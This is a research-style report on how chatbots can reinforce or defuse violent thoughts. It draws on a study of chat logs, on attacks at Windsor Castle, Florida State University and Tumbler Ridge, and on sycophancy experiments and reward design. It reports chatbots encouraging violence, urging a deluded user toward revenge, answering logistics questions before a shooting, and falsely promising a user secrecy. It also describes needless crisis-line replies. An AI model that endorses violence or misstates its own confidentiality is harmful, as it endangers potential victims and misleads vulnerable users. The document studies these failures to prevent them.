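|---|---|
| The company replaced us with cheaper workers | Agree if the evidence supports it, and acknowledge what it cost him |
| It is part of a plan to get rid of people like me | Ask what convinced him, then answer that evidence with specific facts |
| The migrants are attacking us | Point out that they took jobs the company offered and didn't decide to dismiss him |
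| Attacking them would be self-defense | Disagree plainly and at once |

The chatbot might write, "You're right that they brought in cheaper workers, and you lost your job over it. But the people who took those jobs didn't fire you, and hurting them wouldn't be self-defense. Are you thinking of doing something to anyone? What makes you think there's a plan behind it, rather than a company trying to save on wages?" The question about intent again comes first, because if he is planning an attack, the chatbot should address that before discussing the company's motives.

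Arguing about the plan works best when the chatbot responds to the evidence he gives. In the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, the model received each person's reasons and replied to them. A standard paragraph about the benefits of immigration would answer an argument he hasn't made. The chatbot should also say when it doesn't know something, such as what the directors discussed in private.

He will still have a grievance, and he needs something to do about it other than violence. McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, recommend promoting nonviolent activism and addressing grievances without reinforcing extremist narratives. The chatbot could help him find out whether the dismissals were lawful, contact a union or write to his representative. The same company may be underpaying some of the agency workers, which would give him a reason to see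 them as possible allies.

McCauley and Moskalenko also call for more attention to what people believe others think, since that can encourage or discourage violence. A man who spends his evenings on extremist sites may assume that everyone with his grievance secretly approves of attacks. The chatbot can correct that assumption if it has figures for the group. For example, only about 5% of the incels surveyed by Whittaker and colleagues said that violence against people who harm incels was often justified. The chatbot shouldn't invent a similar figure for a group it has no data on, such as unemployed workers.

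He may accept all this and still believe there was a plan. McCauley (2020), in *The ABC Model*, suggests that giving up on changing people's opinions may help keep them from violence. If the man writes, "I still think they planned it, but I'm not going to hurt anybody," the chatbot should respond to the second half. It can say that it disagrees about the plan, that it is glad he doesn't want to hurt anyone, and that it can help him with the letter to the union. Pressing him to renounce the theory as well could make him feel that his identity is under attack and draw the conversation away from what he will do.

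## Recognizing when a chatbot has reinforced violent thoughts

Even when a designer has written careful rules for all of these replies, someone has to read the transcript to find out what the chatbot wrote to the fired man on the twentieth night. That reader then has to judge whether the chatbot calmed him, made no difference or gave him reasons to go further. Researchers have closely examined one small collection of such transcripts, and criminal cases and lawsuits have made parts of several others public.

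### What 19 people's chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from their 19 participants. They found them through a survey, a support group for people whom chatbots had harmed, and journalists, and they left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. To study violent thoughts, they took four steps:

1. They read samples of the logs and defined 28 codes, each for something a user or a chatbot might write.
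2. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, score every message against the relevant codes from 0 to 10. For the codes about harm, they counted only scores of 9 or 10.
3. The model marked 133 user messages as voicing violent thoughts. Two researchers read all 133 and kept 82.
4. They calculated how often each kind of chatbot reply appeared at least once in the three messages that followed.

They did the same for suicidal thoughts, which left 69 messages. One exchange can count in several rows of the table.

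| The chatbot's response | After violent thoughts | After suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Discouraged the act | 16.7% | 56.4% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 33.3% | 9.9% |

The chatbots discouraged suicide more than three times as often as violence. Both figures come from the same 19 logs, so how the researchers chose participants can't easily explain the gap, although a few people sent many of the messages.

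The March 2026 paper gives inconsistent figures for encouragement of violence: a third in its introduction and chart caption, but 17% in one sentence of the results. That sentence may be a mistake, since 17% is also the figure for discouraging violence, or the caption may have the two figures reversed. Anyone who cites the study should mention both figures for encouragement.

The code behind both figures covers suggesting violence as well as helping with it, so neither figure is the rate at which chatbots gave instructions. In the researchers' own example, the chatbot tells a user, "You should want blood," but gives no instructions.

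The coding of the chatbot's replies is a bigger problem, because the researchers read every violent user message but relied on the model to code the replies. When they tested the model on a sample, people agreed with only three of the ten replies it had marked as encouraging violence. The rate was the same for replies marked as discouraging violence and for those marked as acknowledging violent feelings. If the same error rate applied to the table, the true figures would be about 10% for encouragement and 5% for discouragement. The model was probably more accurate here, since these exchanges really were about violence.

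Only two of the 19 participants sent five or more violent messages. If all 82 messages were independent, the 33.3% could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 44%, but they weren't, so the true range is wider. Of the messages the researchers could trace to a model, 81% came from GPT-4o, which is now old. The participants had volunteered because a chatbot had harmed them, and the study had no comparison group of people who voiced violent thoughts and came to no harm. The study therefore shows that chatbots have encouraged violence, but not how often they do so among ordinary users.

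The study also found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages at the same stage. When a user expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in the next three messages. People who are in love with a chatbot would probably talk to it for longer anyway, so the romantic replies may not have caused the extra length. But a long conversation gives a user more chances to return to a grievance, and a user who sees the chatbot as a partner may give its opinion more weight.

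### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

The criminal case against Chail has ended, so its basic facts are better established than those of the lawsuits. He was 19 when he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a weapon on Christmas Day 2021. He surrendered at once when an officer told him to drop it, according to the BBC (2023). The Crown Prosecution Service's *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty* reports that he had recorded a video four days earlier announcing his aim, and that he pleaded guilty to three charges. The judge sentenced him to nine years, according to the sentencing remarks in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *R -v- Chail* (2023).

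He had created his AI girlfriend, Sarai, in Replika, a companion chatbot (one marketed for friendship, romance or emotional closeness). Gizmodo reports that prosecutors claimed he had not decided to act on his thoughts until he shared them with Sarai. The prosecutors came closer than anyone else in these cases to claiming that a chatbot turned a thought into a decision.

It is still the prosecution's interpretation of the order of events, and a decision that follows a conversation need not result from it. Chail's motive came from outside the conversations. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians (The New Daily, 2023). He had also applied unsuccessfully to the British Army and the Ministry of Defence Police (Newsio, 2023). If he wanted those jobs as a way to reach the Queen, his plan may have begun before the conversations. The judge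 found that he had lost touch with reality. Because only Chail was on trial, the court did not have to decide whether Replika's maker shared the blame.

### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. A local television station, WCTV, obtained the accused man's ChatGPT logs from a state's attorney's office. According to the US magazine Mother Jones (2026), the logs show that he wrote about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens in court to school shooters, and asked practical questions, the last of them about three minutes before the shooting began. ChatGPT answered that last question and offered to tailor its response. A later Mother Jones article (2026), based on logs the magazine obtained, describes him as lonely and suicidal in the months before the shooting.

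In the published replies, ChatGPT helped him with practical matters, which it could do without agreeing that anyone deserved to die. A threat assessor with psychiatric expertise told Mother Jones that technical answers can give insecure people a feeling of power. If so, practical help is also a kind of encouragement, but the assessor was drawing on about half a dozen confidential cases.

Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and of designing an addictive product, according to NewsTalk 1230's *AI Report* (2026). OpenAI had not commented on the suit, but had said earlier that it identified the account after learning of the attack and passed the information to the police.

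### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five children and a staff member at a secondary school, and then herself.

Eight months before the attack, OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account. One lawsuit says the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a credible and imminent risk. OpenAI closed the account without a referral, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI confirmed the closure and said it had detected a violation of its usage policy. The shooter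 opened a second account, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (2026). OpenAI found it only after the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to Fortune (2026).

What ChatGPT wrote to her is less certain. *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that Mother Jones published a detailed account of the conversations in September without disclosing its sources. The magazine's publisher is also suing OpenAI over copyright. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes one reply as "You can still be twisted," followed by "Just be clever about it."

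On December 8, the husband of the staff member who died filed a complaint that quotes more of the logs. The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026) describes both the complaint and OpenAI's position:

- He alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly wrote stories, at her request, in which she was the killer. He also alleges that when she said she planned to attack a real shopping mall, ChatGPT replied that it was "not turning you in" and that she could tell it anything "and no one would know".
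- OpenAI accepts that her messages had violent content but says that none of them mentioned the school or the plaintiffs. It says that the complaints quote selectively, and that in the full conversation ChatGPT refused to engage with her "harmful and dangerous" talk and urged her to get help immediately.

Both sides could be right, because one conversation can contain a refusal, a plea to get help and a promise of secrecy. A user could ignore the plea and still rely on the promise. The promise would also have been false, because OpenAI scans conversations and its staff can read the ones it flags. Moore and colleagues list promising to keep information private as one way a chatbot can misrepresent its abilities.

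Outsiders may soon be able to check the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations for signs that the chatbot reinforced violent thoughts. In September, British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In early December, a federal judge in California ordered the conversations made public over OpenAI's objection (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*).

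### When the grievance is a delusion

One participant in Moore and colleagues' study believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first. It wrote that if he still wanted revenge after that, he should take it with her beside him, "as retribution incarnate". The paper also summarizes the logs of a participant, apparently the same man, who thought he had to kill OpenAI's employees and who killed himself while messaging the chatbot. The paper describes no attack on anyone else.

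In this case, researchers read the whole log, not just quotations chosen by a lawyer. The reply was harmful because it treated the girlfriend's death and possible return as real, and because it presented revenge as a question of timing when it should have opposed it.

Two lawsuits make similar claims, which no court has yet tested. In Connecticut, a man killed his 83-year-old mother and himself in August 2025. According to Mother Jones, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she had tried to poison him and called the supposed attempt a "betrayal". OpenAI denies that its products cause harm. In Florida, a suit over another man's death alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, sent him on delusional missions, and that he went armed on one of them and came close to a mass attack. Google replied that its safeguards "generally perform well" but that AI models "are not perfect".

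### Signs of reinforcement in a transcript

These cases suggest five things to look for. They differ in how firmly anyone has established them.

| Sign | What the chatbot writes | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| New grievances | It names an injury or a bad motive that the user hadn't mentioned | Alleged in Connecticut, where it called the supposed poisoning a betrayal |
| A mission | It gives the user or his cause historic or spiritual importance | 37.5% of chatbot messages in Moore and colleagues' logs, though rarely about violence |
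| Praise for resolve | It treats going ahead as brave or clever | Reported from the Tumbler Ridge logs |
| Isolation from others | It claims to understand him as nobody else does, or promises secrecy | At least five such claims to 17 of Moore and colleagues' 19 participants, and the alleged promise at Tumbler Ridge |
| A shift from feeling to logistics | It answers practical questions after talk of despair or anger | The Florida State University logs |

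The shift to logistics is the most urgent sign, because it suggests the person may be moving from grievance toward an attack. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that she sees "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people find validation and practical information in the same place. A reviewer who finds both validation and practical information in one transcript should act before working out whether the user or the chatbot started it.

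In less urgent cases, it matters a great deal whether the user or the chatbot raised an idea first. A reviewer can go through the transcript in order, list every grievance, justification and target, and note who mentioned each one first. The reviewer can then check how the user responded to the ones the chatbot introduced. In the first version of the fired man's conversation, the chatbot introduced the word "contempt". He would have rejected the suggestion if he had answered, "No, he was just nervous," but he would have adopted it as a grievance if he had begun the next night with "he's always had contempt for me".

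Recognizing reinforcement takes patience, because the chatbot's suggestion and its effect may be days apart. Moore and colleagues gave their model only three earlier messages for each reply it scored, so it could detect an openly violent reply but not a grievance the chatbot had introduced the week before. Single quotations also leave out this history. Someone reading the fired man's transcript should look at every reply to a violent message, including those in which the chatbot objected, and then at what he wrote next.

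Several of the signs have harmless versions. A chatbot can praise a man's resolve in calling his brother, or tell a woman that her partner's behavior is abuse when she hasn't used the word. The second reply introduces a grievance, but it may also help her greatly. A reviewer therefore also has to ask whether the new idea was true, and whether it pointed towards hurting someone or getting help. Without transcripts from people who never hurt anyone, researchers cannot tell how often these signs appear when no violence follows.

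### Whether they would have acted anyway

A transcript full of these signs shows that the chatbot responded badly, but not that the person would have refrained from violence without it. In every case, some of the causes lay outside the conversation or are hard to trace to it.

| Case | What else was going on | What the chatbot may have added |
|---|---|---|
| Chail | An old historical grievance and a loss of touch with reality | The decision to act, according to prosecutors |
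| Florida State University | Months of loneliness and suicidal thoughts | Practical answers |
| Tumbler Ridge | Suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospitalization, drug use, violent material online, and visits from the police | Approval and a promise of secrecy, according to the plaintiffs |
| The man with the AI girlfriend | Unknown | The girlfriend he wanted to avenge |

The last case is the clearest because without a chatbot, this man would have had no AI girlfriend to lose, although he might have developed a different delusion. At Tumbler Ridge, the warning signs began years before the attack. The police already knew of the shooter and had at one point taken guns from the home. That history makes it easier to imagine the attack happening without ChatGPT, but a bad reply could also plausibly have pushed someone with that history further.

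An attacker's use of a chatbot is also weak evidence that it reinforced their violent thoughts. About half of American adults use chatbots, so even if chatbots had no effect on violence, we would expect roughly half of adult attackers in the United States to be users. Even conversations about violence are weak evidence, since people planning violence will bring it up with whatever they talk to. One threat assessor told Mother Jones that individual cases do not prove the technology alone can cause violence, because attackers' motives are usually complex.

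A chatbot can still contribute to an attack without being the only cause. It could make the attack happen sooner, or make it deadlier by answering practical questions. It could also take the place of a friend who would have noticed something and told someone. The transcript would not show that last effect, because every reply might be blameless even though the person never talked to the friend.

Some evidence in a case is a better guide to the chatbot's influence than the rest. If a person had a date in mind for an attack before they first opened the app, the chatbot didn't prompt the decision. If they wrote in a diary that the chatbot had convinced them, or dropped their doubts straight after a particular reply, its influence is more likely. Investigators can compare the chat logs with the person's searches, purchases and messages to friends to see which came first. Prosecutors described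 such a sequence in Chail's case. To judge the chatbot's influence in the Tumbler Ridge case, the public will need the dates of the conversations as well as their contents.

### The conversations that ended well

When an attack doesn't happen, nobody sues and no court orders the release of the chat logs. The cases that become public are therefore drawn from the worst outcomes, and they would look much the same whether chatbots increased or reduced violence. The invented figures below describe two worlds in which the same large number of people tell chatbots about violent thoughts.

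| | Chatbots increase violence | Chatbots reduce violence |
|---|---|---|
| Would attack if chatbots didn't exist | 100 | 100 |
| Talked out of it by a chatbot | 0 | 40 |
| Pushed into it by a chatbot | 10 | 10 |
| Attacks that happen | 110 | 70 |

In both worlds, journalists can find ten attackers whom a chatbot pushed into violence, and their chat logs are equally horrifying. The 40 people in the second column never make the news. A company would have to prevent the ten attacks in either world, but it couldn't judge from them whether its chatbot should talk to people about violence at all.

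The 40 are hard to find. A man who came close to hurting his boss and then changed his mind has good reason to keep quiet, because telling the story means admitting what he had planned. The company has his conversation but can't tell whether he stopped writing because he changed his mind, lost interest or moved to another program. Moore and colleagues were also unlikely to hear from him, because they advertised for people whom chatbots had harmed.

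In their logs, the model marked 690 chatbot messages as discouraging violence and 179 as encouraging it, and 12 of the 19 participants received at least five discouraging messages. These counts have the same error rate as before, and most of the messages did not follow one of the 82 in which a user voiced violent thoughts. The study didn't measure whether any of them changed what someone did. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged the Tumbler Ridge shooter to get help, but if it did, that did not prevent the attack.

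A person's claim that a chatbot talked them out of violence would need the same scrutiny as an attacker's chat log. They may be crediting the chatbot with a change that would have happened anyway. The claim would be more convincing if they had already taken practical steps toward violence, stopped right after a particular reply, and told someone else about both at the time.

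## Training models not to agree with violent thoughts

A chatbot can tell the fired man "nobody could blame you" without anyone at the company intending it, because developers train chatbots partly on what people like, and people tend to like agreement. A written rule may not be enough to prevent this, so a designer who wants the chatbot to acknowledge his anger without endorsing revenge has to change what the training rewards.

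### How people's preferences become a tendency to agree

Preference training usually works like this:

1. A developer takes a model that can already write fluent text and trains it on examples of good replies.
2. People compare two replies to the same message, or press thumbs up or thumbs down.
3. A second program, called a *reward model*, learns to predict these judgments. If people mostly preferred agreeable replies, it gives agreeable replies higher scores.
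4. The chatbot writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely.
5. The tendency to agree carries over to conversations that no rater saw, which may include conversations about violence.

The last step is the least certain, because developers also train models specifically on dangerous subjects.

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people chatted briefly with three unlabeled AIs. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, often because they felt it understood them best. Almost half chose one of the others, but a chatbot trained to get the highest predicted score could still end up agreeing nearly every time, because agreement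 is the best single guess about what a user will like.

Dohnány and colleagues describe sycophancy as a *proxy failure*, which happens when a system optimizes an easily measured substitute for what people want. Here the substitute is a user's rating, and people want to be better off in the long run. Ratings are a worse substitute than usual when the user has violent thoughts. The fired man rates a reply within seconds, but any harm comes later and falls mostly on his boss, who doesn't rate the replies.

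### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy, although it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. A man who returns to the same grievance every night would be more exposed to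 this than someone who asks a single question.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had responded well. User approval therefore misled OpenAI both when it trained the model and when it tested it. The company has since promised to block releases over behavior problems even when tests with users look good.

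OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but that did not prevent any of this. Agreement with the Model Spec is only one of the reward signals the company uses, and the others can outweigh it.

In its account, OpenAI doesn't report how often the model fueled anger or whether anyone acted on its encouragement. The account is good evidence that ordinary product changes can push a model towards endorsing anger, but it provides no evidence about violence.

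### Whether "sycophancy" is the right word

In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that a language model that fails to question what a user has written is complacent rather than sycophantic, because a sycophant flatters someone to gain an advantage and a model has none to gain. They say that calling a model a sycophant encourages people to correct its character when they should be examining the rewards that developers chose. Developers can produce a complacent model by accident, or on purpose to keep users comfortable.

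They are right about where the responsibility lies, and their term is useful for deciding what to measure, such as how often a model accepts a false premise without comment. But "complacency" is too weak for some of the worst replies. When the chatbot told the fired man that his boss had been pushing him out for years, it gave him a new grievance as well as leaving his view unchallenged. "Sycophancy" can cover both faults if it describes a tendency in the replies and not a motive.

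### What agreement does to people in everyday conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models took the user's side, using 2,000 Reddit posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Among replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, 47% endorsed it. The typical model gave about 1,400 such replies, so it openly endorsed roughly one statement in ten. The most common subjects were damaged relationships, irresponsible behavior and self-harm, so these rates don't measure how often the models endorse violence. All 11 models are more than a year old.

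According to a 2025 version of the paper, the researchers tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the withdrawn update. It took the wrongdoer's side in all four Reddit disputes that the researchers chose for their experiments on people. Withdrawing the update therefore removed an extreme case of this tendency without eliminating it.

Three experiments tested how such agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table gives the effect of the agreeing AI compared with the disapproving one, on scales from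 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, with a friendly or machine-like tone | Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author changed these effects on judgment. Participants who discussed their own conflict also trusted the agreeing model more, rated its replies about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

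Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that without a neutral AI in the comparison, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from disapproval. They write that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. So if the fired man writes that his boss deserves to be hurt and the chatbot doesn't comment on it, he may well conclude that it agrees.

A later experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral AI, and its result is more reassuring. In it, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either an agreeing or a neutral AI. After one conversation, people who used the agreeing AI did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blaming someone is closer to wanting to hurt them than being slow to apologize is. But the two teams measured different outcomes, and someone could become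 surer of being right without blaming the other person more.

These experiments concern everyday quarrels because Cheng's team asked for low-stakes conflicts, such as excluding someone, to avoid distressing participants. Someone who refuses to apologize for leaving a friend out isn't on the way to attacking them. The effect on certainty is the most likely to carry over to violent thoughts. Eight turns of agreement made people surer that they were right, and a man deciding whether his boss deserves to suffer could become surer in the same way, though no one has tested this.

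### Longer use and warning labels

Most of these experiments involved a single conversation. In the longest study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 Americans either had no AI or talked to an agreeing, neutral or challenging one every other day for three weeks. People with the agreeing AI became slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others. The effect is small, but these interactions are with the people most likely to notice that someone is in trouble.

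Warning users may not be an adequate substitute for changing the model. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with an agreeing AI. Some saw a banner above the chat stating that the AI might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced their trust in the AI, but it did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Everyone talked to the agreeing AI, so the study did not retest the original effect of agreement. It suggests that a label would do little for the fired man, even if he believed it.

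### Political attitudes and one-sided facts

Agreement can also make opinions more extreme. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people and four language models. The topics were gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Brief conversations with an agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants regarded that chatbot as unbiased and one that disagreed with them as highly biased.

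The most useful finding for designers is that the chatbot's one-sided choice of facts made attitudes more extreme, while its validation made the conversation enjoyable. If this also holds for grievances, a chatbot could keep much of the warmth that makes the man willing to talk, as long as it doesn't pick out facts to support his case against the boss. The experiments measured political opinions, though, and holding a more extreme opinion about immigration is very different from attacking migrants.

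### Training a model to be warm

Developers often train chatbots to sound friendly, which might seem to affect only their style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models:

1. They collected real conversations between people and chatbots (1,617 of them, according to a 2025 version of the paper) and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same.
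2. They trained each model on the rewritten replies.
3. They asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.
4. They repeated the questions with a feeling, a false belief or both added to the user's message.

The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Anger made no significant difference to the gap. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a company that tested only refusals would have missed the change. Three models trained on cold, concise replies did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth, not the extra training, caused the errors.

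Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone made no difference, but they changed only the tone of the replies and kept the content fixed. Warmth training changed the content too, which may explain the apparent conflict. Training a model to write warmly can make it less likely to correct people, even if a warm tone is harmless in itself.

The warmth experiments had no human participants and used questions with factual answers, so they can't show that a warm chatbot would endorse revenge. But they give developers a reason to repeat their tests on violent conversations after changing a chatbot's personality, even if the change was supposed to affect only its style.

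### Penalties and hard limits

During training, a developer combines several scores into one reward, and the weight on each score affects which reply wins. Suppose the fired man writes that his boss deserves to be hurt, and the training compares three possible replies. Each has an invented score from 0 to 1 for user approval and another for safety. If *w* is the share of the weight on approval, the total reward is

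*w* × approval + (1 − *w*) × safety.

| Reply | Approval | Safety | Total if *w* = 0.1 | Total if *w* = 0.5 | Total if *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses revenge | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Acknowledges his anger but disputes the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The training favors a reply that endorses revenge when approval has more than about 73% of the weight, and a refusal when approval has less than 20%. In between, it favors the reply that acknowledges his anger but disputes the plan.

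A company can cross the upper threshold unintentionally. Suppose it weights approval at 0.6 and safety at 0.4, which rewards the model more for disputing a revenge plan than for endorsing it. The company then adds thumbs-up ratings as a second measure of approval, also weighted 0.6. Approval now makes up 1.2 of the total 1.6, or 75%, so training rewards endorsing revenge more, although nobody reduced the weight on safety. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update resembles this example but doesn't include the actual weights.

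In this example, safety works as a *penalty*, so an unsafe reply loses points but can make up for them with enough user approval. A *hard limit* instead rules out every reply below a minimum safety score, however much users like it. A minimum of 0.8 rules out the reply that endorses revenge, whatever weight approval is given. The remaining options are to dispute the man's plan or refuse to talk to him, and any weight on approval above 20% favors disputing the plan. With the limit in place, users' preference for warmth helps prevent cold replies.

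The limit works only if the safety scores are accurate. If the scoring program checks only for threats and instructions, it might give "nobody could blame you" 0.85, and the reply would pass. Training would then make such replies more common, because it reinforces whatever the program overrates. A minimum of 0.95 would exclude the reply that disputes the plan and leave only refusal. A hard limit also rejects a reply scored 0.79 but accepts one scored 0.81, although the difference may be noise.

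Designers can reasonably set a hard limit against endorsing violence and use penalties for faults that are a matter of degree, such as showing too much sympathy or asking another question about the scene with the boss. But training only makes a bad reply less likely, so to enforce the limit, the company would also have to check replies before the user sees them.

### What the chatbot may agree with

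People and programs that score replies need a more precise rule than "don't be sycophantic". A workable rule is that the chatbot may agree with the user about feelings and established facts, but not about whether someone did wrong, whether they deserve to suffer for it, or whether to act violently.

| What the man writes | Type of claim | What the chatbot can reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so angry I can't sleep." | Feeling | "That sounds exhausting." |
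| "He read it from a sheet of paper." | Fact that he witnessed | "From what you describe, it was over in minutes." |
| "He did it to humiliate me." | Guilt, inferred from a motive | "I can't tell why he did it that way." |
| "He deserves to be hurt." | Desert | "I don't think he does, whatever his reasons were." |
| "I should go to his house." | Action | "Please don't. Are you thinking of hurting him?" |

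The chatbot has only the man's account, so in its second reply it attributes what it repeats to him. In its fourth, it states its disagreement openly because he might take silence for agreement.

A reply can go from validating a user's feelings to endorsing their judgment of someone else in the next sentence. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions and paraphrased users' posts. One user recalled telling ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. It replied that the user's feelings were justified, then that the colleague had been disrespectful. The user later decided that they had read too much into the situation and that following the advice would have escalated an imaginary conflict. Another user asked for help with an email dismissing a colleague, and ChatGPT's draft portrayed the colleague as a villain. The posts don't show how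 common such replies are, but they illustrate why a scorer should judge each claim in a reply separately.

The rule against agreeing that someone is guilty needs an exception for acts that would be wrong whatever the motive. If a woman writes that her partner beats her, the chatbot can tell her that this is abuse, but it still shouldn't agree that her partner deserves to be hurt. The rule against agreeing with what a user wants to do applies only to violence, so the chatbot can support a legal claim, a complaint or a call to a friend.

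OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy in general, and the company's April 2026 rules on violence direct its models to refuse to provide instructions, tactics or planning. A reply such as "He had it coming" contains none of those three, so a scorer who knew only the rules on violence could approve it, and one who knew only the rule on sycophancy might mistake it for sympathy. The fault is easier to recognize when the scoring rule explicitly mentions agreeing that a person is guilty or deserves harm.

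### Overcorrection

A developer who punishes agreement too heavily may get a chatbot that lectures, sounds cold or refuses to talk. A lecture on why violence is wrong tells the fired man something he already knows. A cold reply may feel like the dismissive remarks that upset participants in the listener experiments. If the chatbot refuses to talk, nobody finds out what he intends.

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, argue against removing affirmation entirely. They analyzed 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, and found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often looked for affirming replies. This is evidence that some people want affirmation, but not that it helps them. One user with anxiety in the same discussions wrote that ChatGPT's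 agreement kept them stuck in a cycle of worry. If the rule against agreement covered only guilt, what people deserve and violent action, models could still give most of the affirmation these users wanted.

Safety measures can also appear when they aren't needed. In the other study by Noshin and Sultana, a user who was correcting ChatGPT's factual errors reported that it repeatedly sent links to a mental health crisis line. A developer who rewards a model for sending such links whenever a user sounds angry could make this happen more often. Users who get crisis links during a factual dispute may stop reading them and miss one they need later.

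Developers can reduce overcorrection by including training examples in which the user is right. If every example about a grievance rewards disagreement, the model may learn to disagree with anyone who complains. For each message from a man who misreads his boss's motives, developers could include one from a worker whose dismissal was unlawful, and reward the reply that tells the worker so. They could also write pairs of messages that differ only in how angry the user is. The chatbot should sound gentler with the angrier user, but its judgment of the facts should be the same for both.

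## Keeping engagement targets from rewarding violent conversations

Engagement optimization can do harm even without sycophancy. A company can train its chatbot never to endorse revenge and still reward it for keeping a fired man talking about his boss. A message like "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" keeps people in the chat without agreeing with them. A designer therefore has to check the product's targets as well as its replies.

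Engagement can influence a conversation in several ways:

| Route | What the company does | Possible effect on the fired man |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewards replies that earn a thumbs-up or another message | Agreeable, open-ended replies become more common |
| Choice of version | Releases the model that people return to most | He gets whatever habits won the comparison |
| Memory | Reuses details from earlier chats | The chatbot brings up the boss before he does |
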